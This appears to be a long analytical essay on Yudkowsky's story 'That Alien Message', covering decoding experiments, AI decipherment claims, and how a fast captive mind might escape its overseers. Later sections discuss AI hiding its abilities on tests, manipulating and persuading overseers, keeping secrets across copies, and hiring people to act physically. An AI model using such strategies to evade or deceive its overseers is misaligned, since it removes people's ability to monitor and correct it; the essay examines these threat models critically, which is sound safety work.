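The critic had a stronger point about how people decode file formats in practice. They usually have the software that writes the files. They type in a known name or date, save, and see which bytes change. Then they alter a byte, load the file and read the error message. If the error is about a negative time, the byte probably belongs to a time. Someone who only receives files can think of any number of explanations but can't run experiments to choose between them. Even with experiments, reverse engineers sometimes learn only that a certain byte must always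 be 203, and never find out why.

Compression makes a message harder for a passive reader to decode. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021), the communications engineer Brian McConnell gives the example of a photograph of the Earth that takes up 27 megabytes uncompressed, 12.9 with lossless compression, and 0.4 as a low-quality JPEG. But compression works by removing repetition, which Reddick and the LessWrong participants used to start decoding. McConnell thinks a reader could hardly guess the compression method and would see only random numbers. He proposes sending an uncompressed primer first. It would start with lines such as "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3", from which the reader learns the symbol for addition, and build up to a programming language. The sender could then include a program in that language to decompress the rest of the message.

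Yudkowsky's aliens send no primer, but they don't compress their message either, possibly because of the speed ratio. The flickering stars are a very fast channel to them, so they would gain little by compressing half a megabyte of image data.

### A Sign in Space

The most realistic trial so far began in May 2023, when the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft at Mars, transmitted a message for an art project called "A Sign in Space". The artist Daniela de Paulis had designed the message with a small group of astronomers and computer scientists. Three observatories picked up the signal and released the raw data. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers took ten days to separate the message from the rest of the radio signal. It was a picture of white dots on black, which they named the "starmap".

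Decoding the starmap took another year. ESA says people translated it into braille and Morse code and turned it into origami and 3D objects. The project's designers neither confirmed nor denied anything, since real aliens would give no feedback.

On 7 June 2024, Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli sent in the answer. Chaffin, who had decades of amateur experience with cellular automata, had suspected that one produced the starmap. De Paulis quotes his account of the method in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*. He divided the picture into blocks of two cells by two. Wherever a block contained exactly one white dot, the dot moved one corner anticlockwise. He repeated this with the blocks in shifted positions, and after 6,625 steps the 625 dots formed diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The picture lasts for a single step, or about a tenth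 of a second in his simulation.

The Chaffins could tell they were right without outside confirmation, because a simple rule applied to scattered dots would almost never draw five recognisable molecules by accident. Each atom is a cluster of 1, 6, 7 or 8 dots, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, so a chemist from anywhere might identify them. But the diagrams also use single and double lines for chemical bonds, which is a human convention. Chaffin told Taylor Nicioli, in *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded*, that he recognised the molecules from chemistry lessons at school.

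People still disagree about what the amino acids mean. The message could show atoms travelling through space and coming together as life if it starts with the starmap, or molecules breaking up if it starts with the molecules. De Paulis has confirmed the amino acids but deliberately left their interpretation open, so people disagree partly because this is a work of art and may have no single right answer. Heller similarly said that real messages could be ambiguous by design. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which people confidently accept a wrong decoding because it is coherent.

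The trials with human solvers compare like this:

| Trial | Length | Time taken | What people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's message | 551 bits | About a year for the last known solution | One of nine recipients found the picture |
| Busch and Reddick | 75,000 bits, repeated | 12 hours | Almost all of the symbols, and a description of the solar system |
| Heller | 1.9 million bits | 1 day for the first solution | The pictures and their scales |
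| LessWrong's first file | 134,080 bits | 2 days | The exact program |
| LessWrong's second file | Output of a ten-minute program | Unsolved by May 2024 | No program |
| A Sign in Space | 625 dots in the picture | 10 days to extract, a year to decode | The molecules, but no agreed meaning |

### AI systems on ciphers and lost scripts

AI models were bad at breaking ciphers until recently. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the Gemini and Mistral models it tested rarely decrypted more than 5% of texts exactly. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 text in which every letter was consistently swapped for another, and asked it to guess the language, undo the cipher and translate. It always guessed English when the original was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but it often identified Polish correctly.

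The message probably contained the information GPT-5.1 needed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to estimate how long an enciphered message must be to have only one sensible solution. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ways to rearrange the English alphabet, or about 2<sup>88</sup>, so a solver needs about 88 bits of evidence to find the right one. A letter would carry 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but in real English it carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits is redundancy, and each letter provides that much evidence against wrong rearrangements. The solver therefore needs about 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2). If the text could be in any of the world's 7,000 languages, the solver needs another 13 bits, or about four more letters. This assumes that the solver knows all of those languages well enough to recognise a sensible sentence.

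Six months after *Rashid*, a newer model solved a real cipher that had defeated people. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of an encrypted letter from 1809. Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, had sent it to Marshal Marmont on the Adriatic coast. The model deciphered it in six hours. Church didn't believe the result at first, but he points out that a wrong key has practically no chance of producing coherent text that also fits the history, which is Shannon's argument applied to a single letter. The case also shows that a writer's efforts to hide a message need not be the main obstacle if the codebreaker knows the underlying language.

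That condition fails for a lost language. The Indus script appears on seals from about 2500 to 2000 BC, in inscriptions typically five signs long. Nobody knows which language it records, or whether it records a language at all. On 24 November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator had deciphered it with Anthropic's Claude. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes their method. Claude first said the task was impossible without a bilingual text. Raj reminded it that Michael Ventris had deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece and Crete, without one. Claude then assigned meanings to the signs, translated them into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and checked which language gave the most plausible names and titles. Old Tamil fitted best. Raj says they have read 150 signs, or 86% of the legible ones.

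As a check, Raj's team scrambled the signs on each seal and ran the test again. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, instead ran Japanese through the same code and found that he could "read" a seal in Japanese as well. Garlapati's check is a better test of the method. Scrambling destroys the usual order of the signs, which is a real pattern whatever the language is, so a wrong translation could still do better on the genuine seals than on the scrambled ones. Japanese should fail if the method can tell one language from another.

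Shannon's arithmetic shows how such a mistake could happen. If each of the 150 signs could stand for any of ten words, there would be 10<sup>150</sup> keys, and a solver would need about 500 bits of evidence to choose among them. Seals that carry a name and a title provide little evidence, since almost any short string of nouns could be somebody's name.

A claim about Linear A, an older script from Crete, has more to support it. Linear A shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so scholars can already guess how much of it sounded. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of the claimant, reports that Tom Di Mino used Claude Code to search the surviving inscriptions. He concluded that the language was related to Hebrew, and he has proposed sounds for 40 signs and translations of 408 words. His key step was reading one unknown sign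 as "na", which turns a verb in a prayer into a known Semitic root meaning "to dwell". Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June 2026. Their best test would be to try his readings on inscriptions he had not used, because he could have chosen the value of one sign to make one word fit.

Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, measure how much of a message's structure a computer can recover without trying to translate it. Their approach builds on *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) and rests on the idea that the right layout should give the data an unusually simple description. They tested it on the message that Drake and his colleagues transmitted from the Arecibo telescope in 1974, a picture of 1,679 bits in rows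 of 23. The computer tried every width from 10 to 100. A width of 11 scored best on the raw complexity estimates, but 23 stood out clearly when the researchers compared each width with shuffled versions of the same bits.

Results were weaker for ancient records. The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete, has signs stamped on both faces and lines that divide the signs into groups. A model trained on one face picked a real dividing point on the other over a false one 76% or 86% of the time, depending on the face, compared with 50% by guessing. For khipu, the knotted cords of the Andes, the computer correctly identified which cord a branch hung from 8.75% of the time, compared with 7.87% by chance. Unlike the khipu makers, the designer of the Arecibo message wanted strangers to find its shape.

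### Reading the flickering stars

The trials suggest that working out the width of the grid, which humanity does in the first few hours of Yudkowsky's story, would be easy. When Reddick tried to decode a real interstellar message made of pictures, she found the layout by changing the width of her text editor's window. The conditions in the story are also favorable, since humanity has half a megabyte of uncompressed data without noise and the whole planet works on it.

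The physics is harder, but the humans in the story have a good way to check their answers, since each new grid tests the surviving theories. Garlapati's criticism of the Indus decipherment wouldn't apply here, because a theory flexible enough to fit anything would predict the next grid badly. The story also includes the problem of several coherent readings, since its two leading theories both fit the first grid. The second grid distinguishes them, although the humans did nothing to influence it. More data can therefore separate theories without any interaction, though the reverse engineer was right that a passive reader has to be lucky enough to receive the right data.

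The trials offer much less support for the part where humanity learns what the aliens mean. Reddick, the Chaffins and GPT-6 Astra all succeeded partly because they already knew things that the sender knew, such as how to write a formula, draw a molecule or spell a French word. Yudkowsky's humans share none of this with creatures from a universe with different dimensions, but they have thousands of years of frames in which the aliens move objects and make signs at the same time. Heller argues that a message needs pictures because symbols alone can convey the grammar of a language but hardly what its words refer to. A moving picture of someone pointing at a rock is probably the best way to show a stranger what a word means, but no trial has tested whether it is enough for a reader who has never shared a world with the sender.

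Once the aliens connect humanity to their Internet, humanity no longer has to wait for the right data. It can send something, see what comes back and try again, as reverse engineers do. If an exchange with an alien server takes a thousandth of an alien second, humanity can fit 300,000 exchanges into the five alien minutes it spends on the network protocols, with almost two years to think about each reply.

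## One mind, one plan, and overseers who notice nothing

Humanity's careful work on the alien network succeeds only if nobody on Earth reveals the plan and no alien looks closely. Being fast or clever doesn't guarantee either condition, and Yudkowsky writes both into the plot.

### Eleven million crews

The people in *That Alien Message* start out divided. When the stars begin to flicker, some warn that the data could be harmful, and others post it on the internet anyway. Scientists then spend years defending two incompatible theories of the grid. But the disagreements stop once people learn that the aliens are unintelligent. Humanity decides to play stupid and sticks to that decision for half a billion years.

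Yudkowsky makes this easier by freezing everyone except the nine cloned geniuses. They are "known to work well together", and computer safeguards supervise them, so someone in the story evidently worried about what a crew member might do.

Even so, eleven million crews, each serving for about 45 years, have to keep the secret. Suppose one person in a million would warn the aliens at some point in their life. Among a hundred million people, about a hundred would do so. For an even chance that nobody ever does, the rate would have to be one in 144 million. One reader called the plan an "unworkable unanimous strategy".

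This calculation treats each person as an independent risk, which is wrong for clones. If they think alike, an argument that fails to persuade one of them will probably fail to persuade the others. The danger to the plan would then come less from odd individuals than from a new idea that changed all their minds at once.

Someone also has to keep a long plan going. Vinge expected his merely fast prisoner to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner, and Yudkowsky's humans keep going almost nine thousand times longer than that. They avoid burning out because each of them lives an ordinary life and hands the work to somebody new, but this requires every new crew to want what the last one wanted.

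Vinge also considered a mind that keeps growing so that it can live indefinitely. He asked what "fellow-feeling" it could have, looking back, with the soul it started as. It might care as little about its original plan. A software mind could avoid both problems by restarting from a saved copy of itself, but the copy would have to learn the plan from notes and decide whether to believe them.

### Nine copies of one model

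An AI could run many copies of itself at once, and we might expect them to act as one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, comparing a single copy of each with a team of nine copies, in which one managed and eight wrote code.

One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. To catch 95% of the cases in the test group of 100 patients, it would have to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Everyone else would cost $500, bringing the average to about $1,445. The agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money.

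With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and roughly 5 points or less for the other two. But the gap does not always grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

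Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a harmful fault when they found one. Across all the models, the single copy led the teams by 24 points, but the lead shrank to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

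Letting the agents chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

So copies of one model don't automatically behave like one mind. Having different jobs and seeing different parts of the work was enough to change what they did. But they never disagreed about the goal, and a modest reorganisation solved most of the problem. A captive civilisation could reorganise itself in the same way. The experiments also involved agents doing ordinary work together in the open, so they don't show whether copies would keep a secret from people or whether one would report the rest.

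### Whose side the reader is on

Most readers side with the humans from the first line, and by the time the word "box" appears they have wanted humanity to succeed for several pages. Yudkowsky therefore hardly needs to argue that the humans would want to escape. The one reason he gives, in passing, is that the aliens can dim stars but are not very bright, and "that much power and that much stupidity" looks dangerous.

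He also never says what humanity does to the aliens afterwards. The story ends with humans finally able to act at a reasonable speed. Many readers assumed the worst, and some of them objected. One asked why we would kill our creators and thought most people would be more inclined to worship them. Another expected humans to want to leave the simulation but cooperate with the beings who ran it.

A third reader replied that even friendly humans might come into conflict with the aliens. To be safe in the long run, the humans would need control of the computer they lived on, since they couldn't count on the aliens to, for example, move it out of an asteroid's path. If the aliens resisted, the two sides would be at war. Tegmark's prisoner, who wants to help the children but still has reason to break out, is in a similar position.

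In the most revealing exchange, a reader asked how moral it would have been to make half a billion years' worth of thinking beings want only what three days' worth of primitive aliens would wish for. Yudkowsky answered that it would be immoral, "of course", and that a Friendly AI, his term for one that is safe and benevolent, should not be a person. He later gave his reasons, among them that a person can suffer from its makers' mistakes and has a claim to decide its own future. The captives in his story are people, which is why we sympathise with them, but readers who assume a machine would share the captives' wish for freedom are giving it a motive that Yudkowsky hoped its designers would leave out.

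A defender can answer that the story is only about what a much faster and cleverer mind could do if it wanted to, and that what it would want is a matter for other arguments. One reader argued in the comments that power helps with almost any goal and that people who can restrict an AI limit its power, so an AI that does not care about people has a reason to remove them. This argument doesn't require the AI to feel resentment or love freedom, but it does assume that the AI pursues goals in the world over a long time and is indifferent to us. The story gives no evidence about how likely that is.

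I think the defence works for the essay's lesson about evidence, where the humans' motives make no difference. It works less well for the escape, because a reader who then expects an AI to break out has accepted claims about both its motives and its abilities.

### The quarrel over the animation

The critic who called the 2024 animation a really bad analogy for AI risk objected, among other things, that the humans in the story have a whole universe to compute with and can run real experiments in it, while an AI has only the machines that people give it. The critic expected humanity to have more computing power than the AI until the AI had taken over part of the world, and thought that taking over that part would be much of the difficulty.

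Another reason was that the aliens seem never to have dealt with a simulated civilisation before, whereas a real advanced AI would come after many weaker ones and exist alongside others built independently. Some of these AIs would probably misbehave and get caught. The critic imagined the aliens opening with a threat instead of a lesson about rocks. They would say that the last people they contacted had attacked their internet, so they were now watching everything and would delete the universe at the first sign of trouble.

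Someone replied that the differences were worth discussing but didn't make the analogy bad. They argued that people should build a general model of how things work, test it against many stories and rely on the model, rather than pick the story that most resembles the present and expect it to happen again. The critic's side answered that this would be fine if the story were only a fanciful possibility, but that it seemed to match what Yudkowsky firmly believes about real AI, including extremely fast progress, no warning shots and automatic hostility.

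Both points seem right to me. If nobody should reason from the story directly, it can't be evidence that overseers will get no warning. That claim has to rest on a model of how AI develops, and the critic's model, with its many earlier and weaker systems, is closer to what has happened so far. The commenter who defended the story as an intuition pump already conceded much of this by applying it only to AIs that were very superhuman, had the wrong goals, and faced no other serious countermeasures.

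### What the aliens never do

The aliens own the computer that runs humanity's universe, but they never pause it, copy it or look inside. They connect it to their internet after half an hour of conversation. They do not ask a second simulated civilisation what it thinks of the first. Even Egan's Daniel Cliff, who loses everything, is more careful. He freezes his creatures' world and spends six months trying to understand them.

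The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three kinds of oversight that real overseers attempt and the aliens do not: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, interviewed 25 experts about how well such oversight would work as AI becomes more capable.

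Giving the aliens better habits would change the story in different ways:

| What Yudkowsky assumes about the aliens | What changes without it | What a defender can still say |
|---|---|---|
| They think billions of times more slowly | At a hundred to one, their three days give the captive 300 days | The captive still has far longer to prepare each reply |
| Their best minds match human undergraduates | They may see through a weak excuse or an odd request | The captive has to fool only the least careful of them |
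| They have no other AIs | Another system could check the captive's messages at machine speed | It might share the captive's blind spots, or take its side |
| They have no record of earlier cases | They know some warning signs and have rules for responding | A far more capable mind may not show the same signs |
| They never pause the simulation | They can take as long as they like over any message | Pausing costs them whatever they wanted the captive for |

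Readers were already arguing about this in 2008. One proposed that future societies monitor powerful computers, communications and laboratories closely enough to stop a dangerous AI. Someone replied that, as in internet security, no defence is really safe from a clever and determined attacker, and that an AI able to out-think the designers would get past their defences too. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay for such precautions until something had gone wrong.

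The objection about cost is stronger because it relies on how people usually behave. Cliff unfreezes his creatures for much the same reason, because his rivals are catching up. The comparison with hackers applies only if the AI is that much cleverer than its guards and the other machines they use.

### Understanding people and persuading them

Humanity's plan depends on learning the aliens' psychology well enough to manipulate them. One of the story's early readers doubted that humanity could learn enough. Knowing an alien world's physics, or even that its inhabitants breathe oxygen and see three primary colours, would still leave a wide range of possible minds, and a trick that worked on one might fail on another. Conversation would narrow the range, and the humans talk with the aliens for thirty minutes of alien time, which is millions of years for humanity.

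But even perfect understanding need not give power. If the captive could predict exactly how an overseer would respond to any message, it could choose the best message, but that message might still fail. Parents often know exactly why a toddler won't put his shoes on and still can't persuade him. Another reader made the point with chess, where even a perfect player can't win from a hopeless position.

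The captive's chances also depend on how many overseers must agree to a request. Suppose it has a 1% chance of persuading any one person. If it needs only one recruit and can try 300 people, it will succeed about 95% of the time. If it needs the consent of five particular people who decide independently, its chance is one in ten billion. Real colleagues talk to each other and make the same mistakes, so the second figure is much too low, but requiring several people to consent can still take away most of a persuasive captive's advantage. Yudkowsky's humans have the easier task because they need only one gullible alien to mix the vials.

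How persuasive AI is in practice is now well studied. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The study covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

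Giving the models information about the person, such as their existing opinion, age and politics, increased the effect by only 0.43 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any psychological technique the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known techniques did worse than that simple instruction. One appeals to the listener's own moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, is a method door-to-door campaigners use.

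This counts against the idea that the way to control people is to study their psychology, but not decisively, because a few facts about someone's age and politics are far less than what Yudkowsky's humans learned in millions of years of study.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions at 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

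Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually did better than the AI's average.

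Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

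That result partly supports the stories, because speed was the main advantage. But the AI used its speed to make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation instead of 12. Vinge's prisoner and humanity in Yudkowsky's story use theirs to think longer about what to say, which the experiment did not test.

The AI could also get people to act. In one experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity, raised it by 6.6 pence.

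Most of the effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. Such fading would not protect the aliens, because they have to give way only once, within three days.

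The larger difference is in what the persuader was asking for. People in these experiments had no duty to resist, nobody had warned them that their partner might be an AI with its own aims, and they lost at most a pound by agreeing. An overseer deciding whether to release a captive would have training and colleagues, and could lose their job. The researchers mention that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people who audit it, but their experiments do not measure how hard that would be.

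### Playing dumb and suspecting a test

The humans in the story also have to hide how clever they are. In the comments, one reader planned to show any AI they built a picture of a bent blade of grass, and to stop work if it came up with anything like general relativity. Someone else replied that an AI clever enough to do that would lie about it. This is a problem for anyone who tests AI, because they can't tell from the score alone whether a system failed on purpose or lacked the ability.

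A system would have to recognise a test before it could fail it on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This makes safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave differently when it does not.

Many tests look artificial, and a capable model would notice this whatever its intentions, so the finding doesn't show that the models have something to hide. It also doesn't show that they can tell tests from real use. If a model suspected a test nine times out of ten during tests, and just as often when helping a customer, its suspicion wouldn't help it distinguish the two. To find out whether models can tell the difference, researchers need to measure how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work.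 They also need to check whether its behaviour changes when it does.

A captive that can never be sure whether it is being tested has a reason to always behave well, which helps its overseers as long as it stays unsure. The humans in Yudkowsky's story don't have this reason, because they never seem to wonder whether the aliens' clumsy lessons are a test, with someone cleverer watching how they respond.

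Researchers can also learn about a model's suspicions from what it writes while working through a task. This written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but it is evidence of a kind the aliens never use. They read none of humanity's discussions about escaping, even though these take place inside the aliens' own computer for half a billion years.

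## Acting on a world that does not speed up

Humanity could plan in secret for half a billion years without changing anything in the aliens' world. *That Alien Message* covers the step from plan to physical power in four sentences. It describes the design work only as "some simulated engineering", and all three generations of machines work the first time.

This is bolder than it looks, because the humans have never built such a machine. In their universe every nanotechnological device melts, just as powerful AI hardware does, so they have to design machines that work under a foreign physics. They also expect the aliens' physics to allow far more powerful computers than theirs, so they have to simulate that richer world on their own weaker computers.

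### Seventy-one hours of waiting

Humanity takes about 44 minutes of alien time to learn to reply, gain Internet access and work out the network protocols. The rest of the aliens' three days, about 71 hours, goes to downloading papers, laboratory work, postal delivery and the machines' self-assembly. Humanity therefore spends nearly all of its half a billion years waiting for alien equipment to finish.

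Humanity could have kept almost the same schedule in this last stage with a speed ratio far below sixty billion. At Vinge's ratio of a million to one, its century of work on protein folding would last 53 minutes for the aliens, and the deliveries would take as long as before.

The general rule has the same form as Amdahl's limit on extra workers. Suppose a share *s* of a project's original time goes to outside processes that nobody can hurry, such as growing cells or waiting for a parcel. A mind *k* times faster does the rest in (1 − *s*)/*k* of the original time, so the whole project takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of the original time. The speedup is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*), which stays below 1/*s* however large *k* gets. If 10% of the original time is waiting, a mind a million times faster finishes the project about ten times sooner.

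| Share spent waiting | Mind 10 times faster | Mind 100 times faster | Mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

If waiting takes up 10% of a project at human speed, a machine that works a hundred times faster than a human finishes the project 9.2 times as fast, and one that works a million times faster finishes it about 10 times as fast. So for most physical projects, it hardly matters whether machine speed is a cautious hundred times human speed or Critch's ten million.

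The formula assumes that the fast mind runs the same experiments as the slow one. If a project needs *N* successive rounds of experiments, each taking time *d*, the total wait is *N* × *d*. Thinking faster changes neither number, but thinking better might reduce *N* and better equipment might reduce *d*, so most of the dispute is about how far *N* and *d* can fall.

### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked almost the same plot in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, FedEx delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next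 day.

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his view, it confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take "calendar time". Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that simulations of a cell could run very fast, but people would still have to check them against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

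He has a good case about ageing, since watching people age takes decades. His case about the escape is weaker, because the captive in the story isn't trying to cure old age. Many proteins fold in well under a second. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, so with unlimited food a single one could become about a kilogram of bacteria in 17 hours. Nothing about machinery that small rules out a three-day timetable.

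Kelly's argument does apply to the number of rounds. Yudkowsky's humans need one round to get the machines right, but if the captive needed fifty rounds of designing, ordering, delivering and testing, and each took a week, it would need almost a year.

Kelly also claims more than he shows. He says that no intelligence, however great, could figure out how the human body works from the existing literature, but he doesn't estimate how much the literature contains. He expects a super AI to speed up science and to ask questions no human would ask, so he and the people he criticises disagree mainly about pace.

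### The drone and the factory

A reader of Critch's post about the slow-motion film made a similar objection using a military drone. If the drone has to wait for a human operator to confirm each shot, an AI that takes it over removes that wait, but the drone flies no faster than before. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a drone moving 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. A drone that normally flies at 20 metres a second would be doing nearly six times the speed of sound, which its motors and wings were not designed for. The AI would have to use the existing drones and power supply to build new ones.

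The same reader conceded that an AI might use ordinary drones far more effectively, for example by choosing the attacks that would most damage an enemy's morale. Another commenter thought faster decisions alone would be a large enough advantage, and compared the situation to a war in which one side gets only four days a year. The comparison fairly describes a hundredfold speed ratio when both sides' equipment is equally slow.

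In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the argument from machines to whole economies. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens as people start using the editor and slowly change how they work.

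Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that can do a task may still fail at it too often to be useful, and developers find these failures by putting products into use. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI are outside the AI and should stay there. An AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design.

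A captive planning an escape could ignore much of this. A company has to win customers, satisfy regulators and retrain staff before a new technology changes anything, while Yudkowsky's humans need only one laboratory to fill an order and one alien to open the package. Slow diffusion wouldn't stop them, but the problem of reliability would, because the vials contain a new product that nobody has tested.

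Narayanan and Kapoor are partly recommending that people keep control of laboratories, money and networks, whereas the aliens hand theirs over within an hour.

### Fewer experiments and more hands

Defenders of the story have several arguments that the waiting could be shorter. The most important is that a better thinker may get more out of experiments others have already done. CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. A cleverer reader of the same papers might have had the idea much earlier. That makes it more plausible that humanity learns more from the alien physicists' experiments than the physicists did.

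But somebody still had to test the idea in living cells. One of the story's first readers asked whether the existing experiments would be subtle enough, since many theories can agree on every result so far and differ only where nobody has measured precisely. The reader's example was proton decay. titotal makes the same point about apples.

Running experiments in parallel also helps, sometimes a lot. Suppose one of a billion designs works, and a test can show whether the working design is in any chosen half of the list. Someone who runs one test a week needs 30 weeks. But all 30 tests can run in the same week if each checks a different binary digit of the working design's number on the list. This works because the researcher can choose all 30 tests in advance. When each result determines what the next experiment should be, as in debugging a machine, using a thousand laboratories instead of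 one may save little time.

An AI without a body can hire people to act for it, which answers the objection that a mind in a box can't touch anything. In the comments on Critch's post, readers imagined a fast AI holding thousands of phone conversations at once, giving each person its full attention and ending the call if it failed to impress them. It could earn money by doing a thousand remote jobs under different names, then set up companies and send employees wherever it needed physical work done. The employees would still work at human speed, have questions of their own, and might talk to each other.

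It also makes the nanomachines less essential. One early reader pointed out that Yudkowsky offered them as the first route he thought of, so blocking that route would protect people about as well as a ban on box cutters protects aircraft from terrorism. Still, employees can't free humanity from the aliens' pace, as the machines do in the plot. Humanity says it could "begin to do things at a reasonable speed" only after the third generation of machines.

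### What else intelligence needs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly and the people he criticises. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would hold it back. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence gains little once something else has run out. Amodei lists five such things:

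- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take the time they take, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose among them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws and customs get in the way, as do people's unwillingness to change and the need to avoid harming them.
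- Physical laws set limits on the speed of signals, the density of chips and the energy that computing takes.

Chaos puts a firm limit on how far ahead any forecaster can predict. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate allow for ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Each extra day therefore requires a larger gain in accuracy than the last.

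The limit on the list that depends most on people would constrain a captive the least. Amodei writes that an AI with good values would respect laws and avoid harm, and that an AI without good values would bring back the risks he discusses elsewhere. The humans in Yudkowsky's story break into servers and pay with stolen money, without asking anyone's permission.

Amodei guesses that such an AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. This suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time, and that more talent could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

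He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. Both views can be right if each cycle of experiments has a fixed delay but any number of projects can run at once. If a cycle takes a year, hardly anything finishes in the first year, but over ten years a thousand projects can each go through ten cycles.

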